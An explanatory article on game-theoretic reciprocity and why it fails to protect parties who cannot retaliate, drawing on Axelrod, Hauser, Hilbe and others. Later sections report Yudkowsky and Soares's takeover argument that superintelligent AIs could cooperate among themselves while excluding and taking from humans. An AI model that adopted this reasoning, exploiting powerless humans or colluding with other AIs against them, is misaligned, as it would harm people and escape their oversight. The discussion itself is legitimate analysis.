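# Reciprocity-based cooperation and those who cannot reciprocate

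## The argument and the terms it rests on

Reciprocity is the practice of answering help with help and harm with harm. Biologists, economists and political scientists use it to explain how cooperation can last among self-interested individuals with no authority over them. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives everyday examples. People wonder how often to invite acquaintances to dinner who never invite them back. A journalist covers an official favourably in the hope of getting the next leak. US senators help their colleagues and expect help in return.

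Reciprocity also works between enemies, because it doesn't require the parties to like each other. On quiet stretches of the First World War trenches, soldiers disobeyed their commanders and held their fire for as long as the men opposite did. In one sector the French never fired first, but fired two shots for every one fired at them.

That independence from goodwill is the strength of the explanation, and it also creates a problem. If soldiers spare each other because the other trench can shoot back, the explanation runs out wherever the other side cannot. The usual examples are animals, people not yet born, and human beings who have lost their power to someone (or something) much stronger. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

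1. Helping or sparing someone usually costs something. Agents who pursue their own interest, or whom natural selection has shaped, will go on paying that cost only if some mechanism makes it worthwhile.
2. Under reciprocity, the partner's expected response makes it worthwhile: help later on, or punishment if the help does not come.
3. Some parties can neither return help nor punish.
4. So reciprocity supplies no reason to treat those parties well.

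The first premise is standard evolutionary theory. According to *Human cooperation* (2013), whose corresponding author is Martin Nowak, defectors always do better than cooperators in a mixed population, so selection eliminates the cooperators unless some structure in how individuals meet and interact favours them. The conclusion then follows almost trivially from the two middle steps. The remaining disputes are over who really is unable to reciprocate, and how much of the decent behaviour in the world depends on anyone's ability to do so.

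Direct reciprocity means helping a partner because that partner can later return the help or punish a failure to help. Indirect reciprocity means helping because third parties observe the act and treat the helper better or worse for it. A party cannot reciprocate if it cannot respond at all, or if any help or harm it could give would make no difference to the stronger party. The argument applies most clearly to direct reciprocity, and it applies to indirect reciprocity only where the third parties do not care what happens to those who cannot reciprocate.

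### Where the mechanism comes from

The biological version of the idea goes back to Trivers's *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). William Hamilton had already explained, in 1964, why animals make sacrifices for relatives, who share some of their genes. According to Stevens and Duque (2016), Trivers removed the need for shared genes, because a sacrifice can benefit the giver if the recipient later returns the help. Some biologists now avoid his word "altruism" here, because an act that on average benefits the actor over a lifetime is closer to an investment. Axelrod and Hamilton analysed the process as a repeated game in a 1981 paper in *Science*, which Axelrod reworked as a chapter of his book. They concluded that cooperation can start and remain stable among unrelated organisms without foresight.

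### The game

The game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These are Axelrod's payoffs, in points, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. If the other cooperates, a defector gets 5 points instead of 3, and if the other defects, 1 instead of 0. Both players can work this out, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Other payoffs would work as long as they kept the same ranking and the payoff for mutual cooperation (here 3) was higher than the average of the highest and lowest payoffs (here 5 and 0). Without that second condition, the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting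 each other.

Repeating the game can sustain cooperation if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do know, both defect in that round because it can't affect any later ones. Both can foresee this, so they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. In Axelrod's version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the chance that the same two players meet again after each round is the continuation probability, δ. (Axelrod writes *w*, and also uses it to reflect people's tendency to care less about later payoffs.) When δ is 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average.

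Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to play this game against one another. Tit for tat, the simplest of the fourteen entries, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with sixty-two entries, and tit for tat won again.

Tit-for-tat is hard to exploit. When δ is 0.9, a player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner can expect 30 points. A player who always defects can expect only 14, from 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of an expected nine further rounds. With these payoffs, nobody in a population of tit-for-tat players can gain by switching to another strategy if δ is at least two-thirds.

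Suppose the tit-for-tat partner is replaced with one who always cooperates, representing a party that cannot retaliate. Constant defection then earns 5 points every round, or 50 in all, against 30 for cooperating. Defection still earns more with a longer future, since at a δ of 0.99 the totals are 500 and 300. The two partners differ in retaliation capacity, *c*, which is how much the weaker party can reduce the stronger one's payoff per round, compared with what the stronger one gets from unopposed exploitation. A tit-for-tat player can reduce an exploiter's payoff from 5 points to 1, so *c* is 4, while for the partner who always cooperates *c* is 0.

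Axelrod proved a general result close to this. A strategy that is never the first to defect can hold its place in a population only if it has at least some chance of defecting in reply to the other side's first defection. He similarly advises legislators to cooperate with colleagues who will reciprocate and not to bother with "someone whose future behavior will not be very much affected".

Axelrod simulated what would happen if successful tournament programs multiplied and unsuccessful ones dwindled. An entry named HARRINGTON did well at first by exploiting weaker programs. After about two hundred generations those programs had started to disappear, and by the thousandth HARRINGTON was extinct as well. Axelrod concludes that exploitation can destroy the environment it depends on. That does not protect the helpless when their exploiter controls how many of them there are, which HARRINGTON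 could not do. A farmer, for example, breeds the next generation of hens, so exploiting hens does not make them scarce.

The tournaments also differ from dealings with the powerless in that a program had to find out which others it could exploit. Defecting to test them risked retaliation, which is partly why no second-round entry managed to exploit the exploitable programs without losing too much against the others. People seldom doubt that a hen, or someone who will be born in three hundred years, is unable to retaliate.

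### Three kinds of inability

The parties who cannot reciprocate have little else in common, and treating them as one group hides what would have to change before reciprocity could protect them.

Future people cannot reciprocate if they are born after we die, because nothing they do can affect us. Someone alive today can bury waste that poisons someone born in 2300, who cannot help or harm them in return. This is true even if the people of 2300 are far more capable than anyone now living. The situation is not even a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, because in that game each player's payoff depends on the other's choice, and here only the later person's does. The next generation or two can reciprocate to some extent. Today's children will staff the hospitals and fund the pensions that today's adults rely on, so treating them well can bring a return.

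Animals live at the same time as humans, and although many can neither understand terms nor enforce them, some can reciprocate. Axelrod points out that an organism needs no brain to play these games, since bacteria adjust their behaviour to what other organisms around them are doing. Stevens and Duque describe a 2008 experiment by Krams and colleagues in which pairs of flycatchers could join in attacking an owl near other pairs' nests. Of 32 pairs, 30 helped the pair that had helped them before, two stayed at their own nest, and none helped the pair that had earlier refused.

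Each flycatcher had a partner much like itself, whose need it could meet or ignore. Axelrod's model also assumes that each player recognises the other and remembers how they have interacted. A pig may well recognise the person who feeds it, but it cannot make its behaviour conditional on a larger pen in any way that person would understand, and it can do nothing to the shopper who buys the bacon. Some cases fall in between. A badly treated horse may refuse to work, and a starved hen lays fewer eggs, so their owners have a selfish reason to look after them. That reason is like the one for oiling a machine, and it ends when more care stops adding to the yield.

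Unequal power makes reciprocity harder to sustain even within a species. Some biologists argue that a dominant animal is likely to gain far more by cheating a subordinate than by reciprocating.

People who have lost their power are present and understand the terms, but the stronger side has stopped needing what they offer or stopped fearing what they can do. One can happen without the other. Workers whom machines have replaced may still be able to riot, and a disarmed population may still have labour that its rulers want. But that labour gives them leverage only if they can withhold it, so its value does little to protect them where the rulers can force them to work.

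Axelrod gives several examples of cooperation breaking down when one partner is in decline. According to Caesar, Pompey's allies deserted him once they thought his prospects hopeless, following the common rule that a man's friends become his enemies in adversity. When a manufacturer begins to fail, even its best customers start refusing to pay, claiming defects or late delivery. A member of Congress who looks likely to lose the next election may have trouble doing business with colleagues on the usual terms. In each case, others have less reason to cooperate because they don't expect the partner to be around long enough to make good treatment worthwhile.

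Permanent subjection is a harder case, because the relationship may go on indefinitely while the weaker side can no longer choose whether to cooperate. Axelrod's model excludes this case by assuming that neither player can eliminate the other or walk away, and that each can cooperate or defect on every move. The model does allow inequality, since the players' payoffs need not be of the same size or even in the same units. But Axelrod's results no longer apply once one side can take away the other's choice. The stronger side can then also decide whether there is a next round, so the continuation probability is no longer outside both players' control.

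Weak individuals can sometimes recover leverage by combining. *Machine Ethics*, a short paper by Pereira on what the evolution of morality might teach designers of machines, summarises Christopher Boehm's work on hunter-gatherer bands. In Boehm's view, theorists have concentrated too much on cheats and neglected bullies "who simply take what they want". Bands policed bullies together, sometimes with great violence. This is still restraint through punishment, but by the group, and it works as long as the group can win. Some people who worry about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field, fear that even all of humanity together could lose to it. Whether trade would protect people even then is a separate dispute.

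### What does not follow

The argument's conclusion is only that the strong lack one particular reason to treat the powerless well, not that they always mistreat them. In the game, players have a motive to exploit because exploitation earns 5 points where cooperation earns 3. If the stronger party has nothing to gain by doing harm, self-interest gives it no motive for harm either. For example, a beetle in a remote forest has no leverage over anyone, but people mostly leave it alone, at least until they have something to gain from cutting down the trees.

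The argument also implies nothing about moral worth. An infant's pain may matter as much as anyone's, although the infant can do nothing about it. Some philosophers do tie moral claims to the capacity for mutual benefit. Hume and Gauthier are usually cited here, in connection with contractarianism, the view that moral rules are those self-interested agents would agree to for mutual advantage. Getting from "there is no reciprocal reason to spare them" to "nobody wrongs them" requires a further premise, which one can reject while accepting all four steps above.

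Reciprocity is also not the only source of kindness. Parents feed children who have not yet done anything for them, and Hamilton's theory of shared genes explains this without any expectation of return. Some helpful behaviour benefits the helper whatever the recipient does next. Axelrod assumed self-interest in order to study the difficult case, in which concern for others is not enough to secure cooperation. He notes that a sister's interests can include her brother's welfare, and that the payoffs in the game already include any regard the players have for each other. If a stronger party cares enough about a weaker one, taking advantage may no longer be its best option, and the situation is then not a prisoner's dilemma.

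Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, separates voluntary cooperation, which requires trust because a partner might exploit it, from coerced cooperation, where a credible threat of punishment removes that risk. Trust, as he uses the term, means accepting vulnerability because one expects the other side to have good intentions or behave well. A party that cannot retaliate cannot coerce, so it has to rely on trust, and that trust is well placed only if the stronger side has some motive other than fear of punishment for behaving decently. Kuipers treats ethics as a body of evolved cultural knowledge that promotes the welfare of a society and through it the welfare of its members, which leaves open how non-members fare. He adds that supporting trust and cooperation is not the only function of ethics.

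Successful reciprocity among the strong can even make everyone else worse off. Two firms that dominate an industry may each keep prices high because each expects the other to do the same. This is the kind of stable cooperation Axelrod describes, and consumers pay higher prices because of it.

The argument also applies more strongly to some agents than to others. An agent that recalculates its advantage each time will drop a partner as soon as the partner loses its leverage, but evolved creatures may behave differently. On Boehm's account, as Pereira reports it, conscience began with fear of the group's punishment. People who absorbed the group's rules did better than people who did not, and modern human empathy grew out of this. If that is right, reciprocity and punishment helped to produce feelings that do not depend on the other party's leverage, and a person may pity an animal that could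 never repay or punish anyone. The four steps cannot settle how far such feelings extend or how well they hold up when kindness requires a large sacrifice, because these are empirical questions.

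## Repeated-game models when one side cannot retaliate

With Axelrod's payoffs and a discount factor δ of 0.9, constant defection earns more than constant cooperation against a partner who never retaliates, but less against a tit-for-tat partner. Most weaker parties fall between these two cases because they can hurt the stronger side somewhat. A short derivation shows how much retaliation is enough to protect them.

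### How much retaliation is enough

Suppose the weaker party cooperates until the stronger one betrays it, and then retaliates in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. Let T be the stronger party's payoff in a round when it exploits a cooperating partner, R its payoff when both cooperate, and P its payoff when the partner is retaliating. In Axelrod's game these are 5, 3 and 1. The next round happens with probability δ, the one after it with probability δ², and so on, so a stronger party that always cooperates can expect

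R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If it betrays its partner now, it gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation pays at least as well when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns this into R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Every round looks like the one before it, so a party that gains nothing by betraying its partner now would gain nothing by doing it later.

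With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold for Grim is 2/4, or 0.5. The threshold for tit for tat is two-thirds because a player can alternate between betraying a tit-for-tat partner and making up with it, which Grim does not allow.

T − P is the weaker party's retaliation capacity, *c*, so the condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R) / c.

The table keeps T at 5 and R at 3 and varies *c*.

| Retaliation capacity *c* | Exploiter's payoff per round under retaliation | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Average number of rounds at that δ |
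|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 2 | 3 | none below 1 | – |
| 1 | 4 | none below 1 | – |

When *c* is 2, the stronger party gets 3 points a round even while the weaker one retaliates. That is as much as it would get by cooperating, and it has also collected 5 points in the first round, so cooperation is never the better choice, however long the game lasts. The weaker party has therefore already lost its protection when it still has half the retaliation capacity of a tit-for-tat player. For example, suppose decent wages cost an employer 2 points a month more than bad wages, and the worst strike its workers could organise would cost it 1.9 points a month. The employer does better to pay bad wages, even if the strike never ends.

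A weaker party can also lose protection even if its power to retaliate stays the same. If machines take over much of its work, the stronger side gains less from cooperating with it. If R falls from 3 to 2 and the other payoffs don't change, a party whose *c* is 4 needs a δ of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

The condition can also be written as T − R ≤ δ*c*, where δ*c* is the most that the stronger party will give up per round to keep cooperation going. At a δ of 0.9, that is 3.6 points when *c* is 4 and 0.9 points when *c* is 1. So if the terms can vary, a party that is losing power may keep a deal on steadily worse terms, as when a tenant with fewer options pays a higher rent. Some treatment can't be reduced gradually, such as whether a prisoner goes free, and in those cases the stronger party stops cooperating entirely once δ*c* falls below T − R.

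### Unequal partners

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, worked out the same condition for groups whose members differ in what they own and what they can produce. Their model is a public goods game with *n* players. In each round player *i* receives an endowment eᵢ and chooses what fraction of it, xᵢ, to put into a common pot. Each contribution grows by a factor rᵢ, the contributor's productivity, and all players share the pot equally. Player *i*'s payoff for the round is

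uᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼeⱼxⱼ + (1 − xᵢ)eᵢ.

The first term is the player's share of the pot and the second is what the player kept. Every r lies between 1 and *n*, so a contribution makes the group richer but returns less to the contributor than it cost. In a single round nobody contributes. If the game continues with probability δ, everyone can contribute everything in equilibrium only if the following holds for each player who has an endowment:

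(δ/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼeⱼ ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ.

The right side is what player *i* saves in one round by keeping the endowment, and the left side is δ times what *i* loses per round once the others stop contributing. This condition has the same form as δ*c* ≥ T − R, with *c* now determined by the other players' endowments and productivities.

As one player's share of the endowments grows, that player gains more by withholding contributions and loses less if the other player retaliates. Hauser and colleagues prove that, for every δ, full cooperation is impossible once one player's share exceeds some threshold below 100%. If two players both have a productivity of 1.6, the threshold is 80% even with δ close to 1. The other player may still hold almost a fifth of the endowments, but withholding them is too small a threat to sustain full cooperation.

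If the players are equally productive, cooperation is easiest to sustain when their endowments are equal. If one is more productive, giving that player a larger endowment can make cooperation easier. In a two-player game, a player whose productivity is 1.9 recovers 95% of any contribution, while one whose productivity is 1.3 recovers only 65% and so has a much stronger incentive to defect. Moving some of the second player's endowment to the first reduces what the second can gain by defecting and increases what the first can withhold in response. With these productivities, full cooperation requires the lowest δ when the more productive player has about 2.2 times the other's endowment.

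Hauser and colleagues also simulated players who occasionally compare their strategy with a random alternative and tend to switch if the alternative has a higher payoff. Cooperation did not evolve when one player received almost everything. Grim mattered less because players in these simulations sometimes defect by mistake, and Grim never recovers from a mistake. Cooperation depended on win-stay lose-shift, a strategy that contributes everything after a round in which all players gave the same fraction of their endowments and otherwise contributes nothing.

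They then ran the two-player game as an online experiment with 436 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each pair had 100 tokens a round between them and played at least 20 rounds, with a 50% chance of another round each time after that. The researchers randomly assigned pairs to five treatments, and 203 of the 218 pairs finished. In the table, the lowest δ comes from putting each treatment's numbers into the condition above, and the surplus is the pair's earnings beyond its endowments.

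| Treatment | Endowments (players 1, 2) | Productivities (players 1, 2) | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Share of endowment contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Endowment inequality | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Productivity inequality | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
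| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | none below 1 | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Contributions were high in the three treatments where the condition is easy to meet and low in the other two. The aligned treatment produced the largest surplus, which is the basis for the finding that some inequality can help. Its participants did not contribute a significantly larger share than those in the productivity treatment, but the more productive player held more of the tokens.

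Aligned inequality helped because full cooperation cost the richer player less than 4 tokens a round. The poorer player could take only 16 tokens a round from the richer one by withdrawing, the smallest such threat in the experiment, but that was enough. In the misaligned treatment, the poorer player could take away about 24 tokens, but cooperating cost the richer player 26. If both contributed everything, each would end a round with 72.5 tokens, while the richer player could have 75 by ending cooperation altogether.

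Players still cooperated to some extent under misaligned inequality, though. The richer players contributed 39.7% of their endowments and the poorer ones 62.9%. In 12.4% of rounds both players gave 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had. The condition allows this smaller bargain at a δ of about 0.37, and the bargain leaves each player 15 tokens better off than no cooperation would. When the terms can vary, we should expect the party with less leverage to give a larger share of what it has, as the poorer players did here.

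None of this helps a party with nothing to withhold. Hauser and colleagues find that in certain games, giving some players no endowment can be optimal for the group. Those players still do well because the rules divide the pot equally among everyone. Outside the laboratory, someone has to decide to include them, and reciprocity gives the contributors no reason to do so.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the five treatments in person with students at Beijing Normal University, as part of a set of experiments with more than 1,600 participants. Aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus and misaligned inequality the smallest. Participants contributed about 70% of their endowments in the cooperative treatments and about 55% under misaligned inequality. The advantage of aligned inequality also held in groups of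 four.

The effect disappeared in a second game, where both players received a fixed reward if their contributions reached a threshold, and nothing otherwise. Unequal endowments then lowered the surplus whether or not the richer player was the more productive one, because players disagreed about how much each should contribute. Reciprocity explained little of what people did in this game. In a substantial share of the pairs where the richer player was also the more productive one, that player reached the threshold alone, and the poorer player collected the reward too. So a weaker party without leverage can still benefit when a stronger one wants something it cannot keep to itself.

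### Extortion

The stronger side can also deliberately impose worse terms. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one participant in each group played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two partners at once over 60 rounds, using Axelrod's payoffs at 10 euro cents a point. In 29 groups, that participant could replace one partner every ten rounds with a third player, who earned nothing while waiting. In another 17 groups, the participant could not replace partners.

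Players who can be replaced have a weaker threat of retaliation, because defecting in protest may get them replaced. Hilbe and colleagues classed a powerful player as an extortioner if that player cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made cooperation profitable for them. Thirteen of the 29 players who could replace partners met this description, against one of the 17 who could not. The extortioners cooperated in 37.1% of rounds and their partners in 59.2%. Extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1 cents, while non-extortioners with the same power and their partners each earned 22.1 cents. Giving in to an extortioner still made sense, because mutual defection would have earned the partner only 10 cents.

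The other 16 powerful players did not exploit their position this way, although doing so would probably have earned them more. A model that assumes the stronger party is purely self-interested therefore overpredicts exploitation, at least among the usual subjects of behavioural research playing for small sums.

### Threats that cost too much to carry out

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who retaliates against a defector by no longer cooperating goes from 0 points a round to 1. Withholding a contribution in the public goods game also always leaves a player better off in the short run. But outside these games, retaliation can harm the people who retaliate, since strikers lose their wages and rebels may be killed.

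For this reason Hauser and colleagues require a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which no player has an incentive to deviate after any history of play. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. Suppose the weaker party gets 3 points a round from cooperation, 1 from submitting to exploitation and −3 from resisting, and that resistance takes 4 points a round from the stronger party (*c* = 4). A threat of permanent resistance should then secure cooperation whenever δ is at least 0.5. Once the stronger party has betrayed it, however, permanent resistance leaves the weaker party 4 points a round worse off than submitting, with no later gain, so a stronger party that expects it to give in can act as if *c* were zero.

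A short campaign of resistance is more believable if it restores cooperation. The weaker party would lose 4 points in one round of resistance and gain 2 points in each later round, which is worthwhile if δ is at least two-thirds. But a short punishment has to hurt more. At a δ of 0.9, permanent retaliation deters the stronger party when *c* is at least 2.2, while a single round of retaliation requires a *c* of at least 4.2. A party may therefore have enough power to deter a betrayal through a long fight but be unable to sustain one.

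### When the weaker party's power has an end date

Now suppose retaliation is easy and *c* is 4, but both sides know that the weaker party will lose all its power after round 100. From round 101 the stronger party will exploit it, whatever has happened before. The stronger party therefore has nothing to lose by betraying it in round 100, because the weaker party will be unable to punish it afterward. The weaker party can foresee this, so it has no reason to cooperate in round 100 either.

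Cooperation then unravels back to the first round, as it does when players know which round is the last. Here, a known end to one side's power to retaliate is enough to cause this, even if the relationship goes on indefinitely.

If the weaker party's power declines gradually, it stops deterring exploitation before it reaches zero. Suppose *c* starts at 4 and falls by 0.1 each round. It takes 40 rounds to reach zero but only 20 to reach 2, at which point the stronger party no longer prefers cooperation to exploitation under retaliation. Cooperation unravels backward from that round, so the weaker party can lose its protection at the outset, while all of its power is intact.

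The argument depends on a known date. If the weaker party instead has some chance *q* of losing its power after each round, the stronger party will exploit it after the loss in any case, and only the rounds before the loss can affect its choice. The condition becomes

δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R) / c.

With δ at 0.9, cooperation survives a *q* of up to 44% per round when *c* is 4, but only up to 11% when *c* is 2.5. Cooperation can thus survive a considerable risk to the weaker party's position if nobody knows when that party will lose it, but the less power the party has to begin with, the less risk cooperation can survive.

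Experimenters design their games to avoid this problem. Hauser and colleagues ended their games at random for this reason, and Hilbe and colleagues did not tell participants exactly how long theirs would last. The full argument also requires each player to reason backward step by step from a distant date and expect the other to do the same, so it is more convincing when that date is five rounds away than when it is five hundred.

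For people not yet born, δ is zero. The threshold (T − R)/*c* is above zero whenever exploitation brings any gain, so no value of *c* satisfies the condition. For farm animals, the problem is a small *c*. A dairy farmer deals with the same cow every day for years, so δ is high, but that does not protect the cow if *c* is no larger than T − R.

### What selection favours when power is visible

So far the stronger party has calculated its advantage, but natural selection can produce the same result without calculation if individuals can see who is able to retaliate. If one partner in ten cannot retaliate and δ is 0.9, a strategy that cooperates with everyone earns 30 points per partner. A strategy that cooperates only with those able to retaliate earns 30 points from each of nine partners and 50 from the tenth, an average of 32, so it spreads. Whatever δ is, it earns 2 more points in every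 round with a powerless partner, as long as it makes no mistakes about who is powerful and nobody else punishes it.

Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, modelled the evolution of cooperation among partners who are unequal but not helpless. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player pays a cost, here called *k*, to give the partner a benefit. A high-power player gives (1 + α)*b* and a low-power player gives (1 − α)*b*, so α measures the inequality and the total benefit stays the same. Players either reciprocate through tit for tat or always defect. Their equations imply that a high-power player does better by reciprocating with a low-power one only if

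δ > k / ((1 − α)b).

The earlier threshold applies here too. The strong player saves *k* by defecting, and the weak one can withhold (1 − α)*b* in response. If *b* is 1 and *k* is 0.4, cooperation between equals requires a δ above 0.4, and an α of 0.5 raises this to 0.8. At an α of 0.6 no δ is enough, although the weaker partner can still provide 40% of the normal benefit.

Colnaghi and colleagues then let strategies depend on power. Individuals were in strong and weak positions equally often, and could follow different rules with equal, stronger and weaker partners. Cooperation declined as inequality grew. Strategies that took power into account had no selective advantage in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but they did in the snowdrift game. In that game, two people need a job done, such as clearing a blocked road, and either would rather do it alone than leave it undone. Each player does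 best by doing the opposite of the other, so a difference in power may help settle who does the work.

The result for the prisoner's dilemma limits where the simple arithmetic applies. The 50 points came from a partner who keeps cooperating however often they are betrayed. In Colnaghi and colleagues' model, every weak partner can withhold something, and a tit-for-tat partner does so after the first betrayal. No one in the model stays weak permanently, either. The evolutionary argument is therefore strongest for parties who are permanently and completely helpless, such as farm animals, and much weaker for those who are merely at a disadvantage.

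### Leaving instead of retaliating

Individuals too weak to win a fight may still be able to avoid it. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, simulated groups of 20 players who repeatedly visited one another and contested a resource. Each player could be aggressive or give way. Two aggressive players normally both did badly, while a player who gave way to an aggressive one still received a payoff of 0.4. When players were equally powerful, the group settled on a convention that avoided fights, such as hosts giving way to visitors.

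The researchers then ranked the players and, whenever two aggressive players met, gave the higher-ranked one a reward, *f*. When *f* was below 0.4, the convention held for everyone, because even a top-ranked player did better by giving way to an aggressive opponent than by fighting. Above 0.4, the top-ranked players became aggressive with everybody. When players met at random, the convention collapsed entirely when *f* reached about 0.7, and the group split into an aggressive top half and a submissive bottom half.

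When players could choose whom to visit, most of them kept the convention at every level of *f*. Players learned to avoid the bullies, and consistently aggressive players never made up more than about a fifth of the group. In a further version, where rank depended on accumulated payoffs, bullies whom others avoided lost their rank. Long-run inequality disappeared, although individuals kept moving up and down the ranking.

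When ranks were fixed, avoidance only partly protected the weak. Other players almost never visited the top-ranked player, but it kept visiting them, and they had to give way. In the version where bullies lost their power, that power came from interactions that other players could have with someone else instead. A caged hen or a conquered population has no such choice, and a stronger party that can take what it wants without a willing partner loses little when others avoid it.

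## Models of indirect protection through reputation, uncertainty and shared reasoning

A caged hen can neither retaliate nor leave. Any self-interested reason to spare such a party has to involve somebody else, such as a neighbour who is watching or a protector who can retaliate in its place. Theorists have also argued that a stronger party should hold back when it isn't sure whom it is dealing with, or when its choice is linked to the choices of others who reason as it does.

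### Reputation

In 1998 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published a model of indirect reciprocity in which the same two individuals hardly ever meet twice, so they can rarely repay a favour directly. In each encounter one of them can help the other, which gives the other a benefit *b* at a cost *k* to the helper. Helping raises an individual's score and refusing lowers it. Individuals called discriminators help only those whose score is high enough.

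Suppose a discriminator knows a recipient's score with probability *q* and gives everyone else the benefit of the doubt. If each individual is a donor once and a recipient once, a reliable helper pays *k* and receives *b*. Someone who never helps pays nothing and still receives *b* from any donor who hasn't heard about them, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Helping earns more if b − k > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

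q > k/b.

If a donor loses 40% as much from a favour as the recipient gains, donors must know the reputations of more than 40% of the people they meet.

This condition doesn't depend on whether the recipient can repay the donor, but everyone in the model takes turns giving and receiving. Someone who can never help can't earn a good score, and if observers treat that inability as refusal, discriminators won't help that person. Observers therefore have to distinguish people who can't help from people who won't.

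Observers also have to care how others treat outsiders. Suppose a share *m* of observers later withhold help from anyone they know has harmed an outsider. An actor then loses qmb in help by harming the outsider and gives up *k* by sparing them, so sparing the outsider is in the actor's interest only if qm > k/b. With k/b at 0.4 and *q* at 0.8, more than half of the observers must object. If none do, sparing the outsider is never in the actor's interest, even when everybody knows what happened.

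Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, expect AIs that respect one another's property not to object if one of them takes things from humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the subject, they point out that you wouldn't think a man a thief because you saw him take eggs from a hen in his barn. They argue that the AIs could follow strict rules among themselves that don't cover humans, and that all the AIs would be better off for leaving humans out.

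A reputation for honesty need not depend on how someone treats everybody, because it is a prediction about how they will treat the observer. Taking eggs from hens doesn't predict that a farmer will rob his neighbours. Reputation can still protect hens to some extent. A man who tortured them for fun would lose standing in many places, because some of his neighbours would care about the hens and others would wonder what he might do to people.

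The second group need not care about hens, but they must have some doubt about the man's character. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs may be able to remove that doubt by inspecting each other's minds, or by redesigning themselves so that others can verify their honesty. An observer who can check directly has little to learn from how the other party treats the helpless.

Observers may also object because they could become helpless themselves. Someone who expects to be old and frail one day has a selfish reason to avoid dealing with people who rob the frail. This motive protects the sick and the elderly much better than it protects animals such as hens, because people don't expect to be in an animal's position.

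### Not knowing who is powerless

A strategy that singles out powerless partners can spread when everyone can identify them. Now suppose the stronger party can't tell which partners are powerless. Axelrod's payoffs apply again, δ is 0.9, and a partner who can retaliate does so permanently after the first betrayal.

Compared with the 30 points for cooperating throughout, exploiting a powerless partner gains 20 and exploiting a capable one by mistake loses 16. If *p* is the chance that the partner is powerless, exploitation pays only when

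20p > 16(1 − p),

or when *p* is above 16/36, about 44%. Below that, a powerless partner is as safe as a capable one.

The general threshold is 1 − (T − R)/(δ*c*), where *c* is the retaliation capacity of the capable partners. If *c* falls from 4 to 3, the threshold falls to 26%, so the powerless lose protection when the capable people they resemble grow weaker. A longer future helps only a little, since the threshold with a *c* of 4 stays at or below 50% even as δ approaches 1.

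Capable partners have an incentive to ruin this arrangement. If *p* is above 44%, the stronger party will exploit everyone, including those who could have deterred it. The capable can avoid this by demonstrating their strength, for example with a one-day strike. *p* then rises for those who did not strike, so the weakest members of a mixed group may end up worse off.

The stronger party can also test its partner by defecting in the first round and cooperating in the second. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, it retaliates in the second round, and the stronger party then cooperates for good and earns 29.3 points instead of 30. If the partner doesn't retaliate, the stronger party can exploit it from the third round on and earn 48.2. Testing is therefore worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 4%. In a note to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares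 describe a program that tests its partner this way, defecting early and returning to cooperation if the partner retaliates.

Forgiving partners are the easiest to live with, but they give the powerless the least protection. Permanent retaliation protects the powerless much more, because anyone who tests whether a partner can retaliate can lose 16 points from a single test. In either case, the protection lasts only while others doubt that the powerless are really powerless. It therefore helps a government with an ageing army or a union losing members more than it helps a hen, which clearly cannot retaliate.

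### Guardians

Sometimes another party retaliates on behalf of one that can't. Parents do this for infants, and a state does it when it prosecutes someone who steals from a patient in a coma. The calculation is the same as before. If a guardian with a *c* of 4 will retaliate permanently with probability *g*, it is in others' interest to spare the ward when gδ*c* is at least T − R. At a δ of 0.9, *g* must be at least 56%.

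A guardian can protect a party that has no power, even when everyone knows who is powerless, whereas protection that relies on uncertainty fails once this is known. But protection by a guardian has several weaknesses.

A guardian may lack a motive to retaliate on a ward's behalf. A party that retaliates for itself may restore cooperation it benefits from, but a guardian may suffer losses in a fight and gain nothing. If the stronger party knows this, it can ignore the guardian's threat to retaliate. The guardian therefore needs some other reason to act, such as love for the ward, a salary, or the good opinion of neighbours who expect guardians to do their job.

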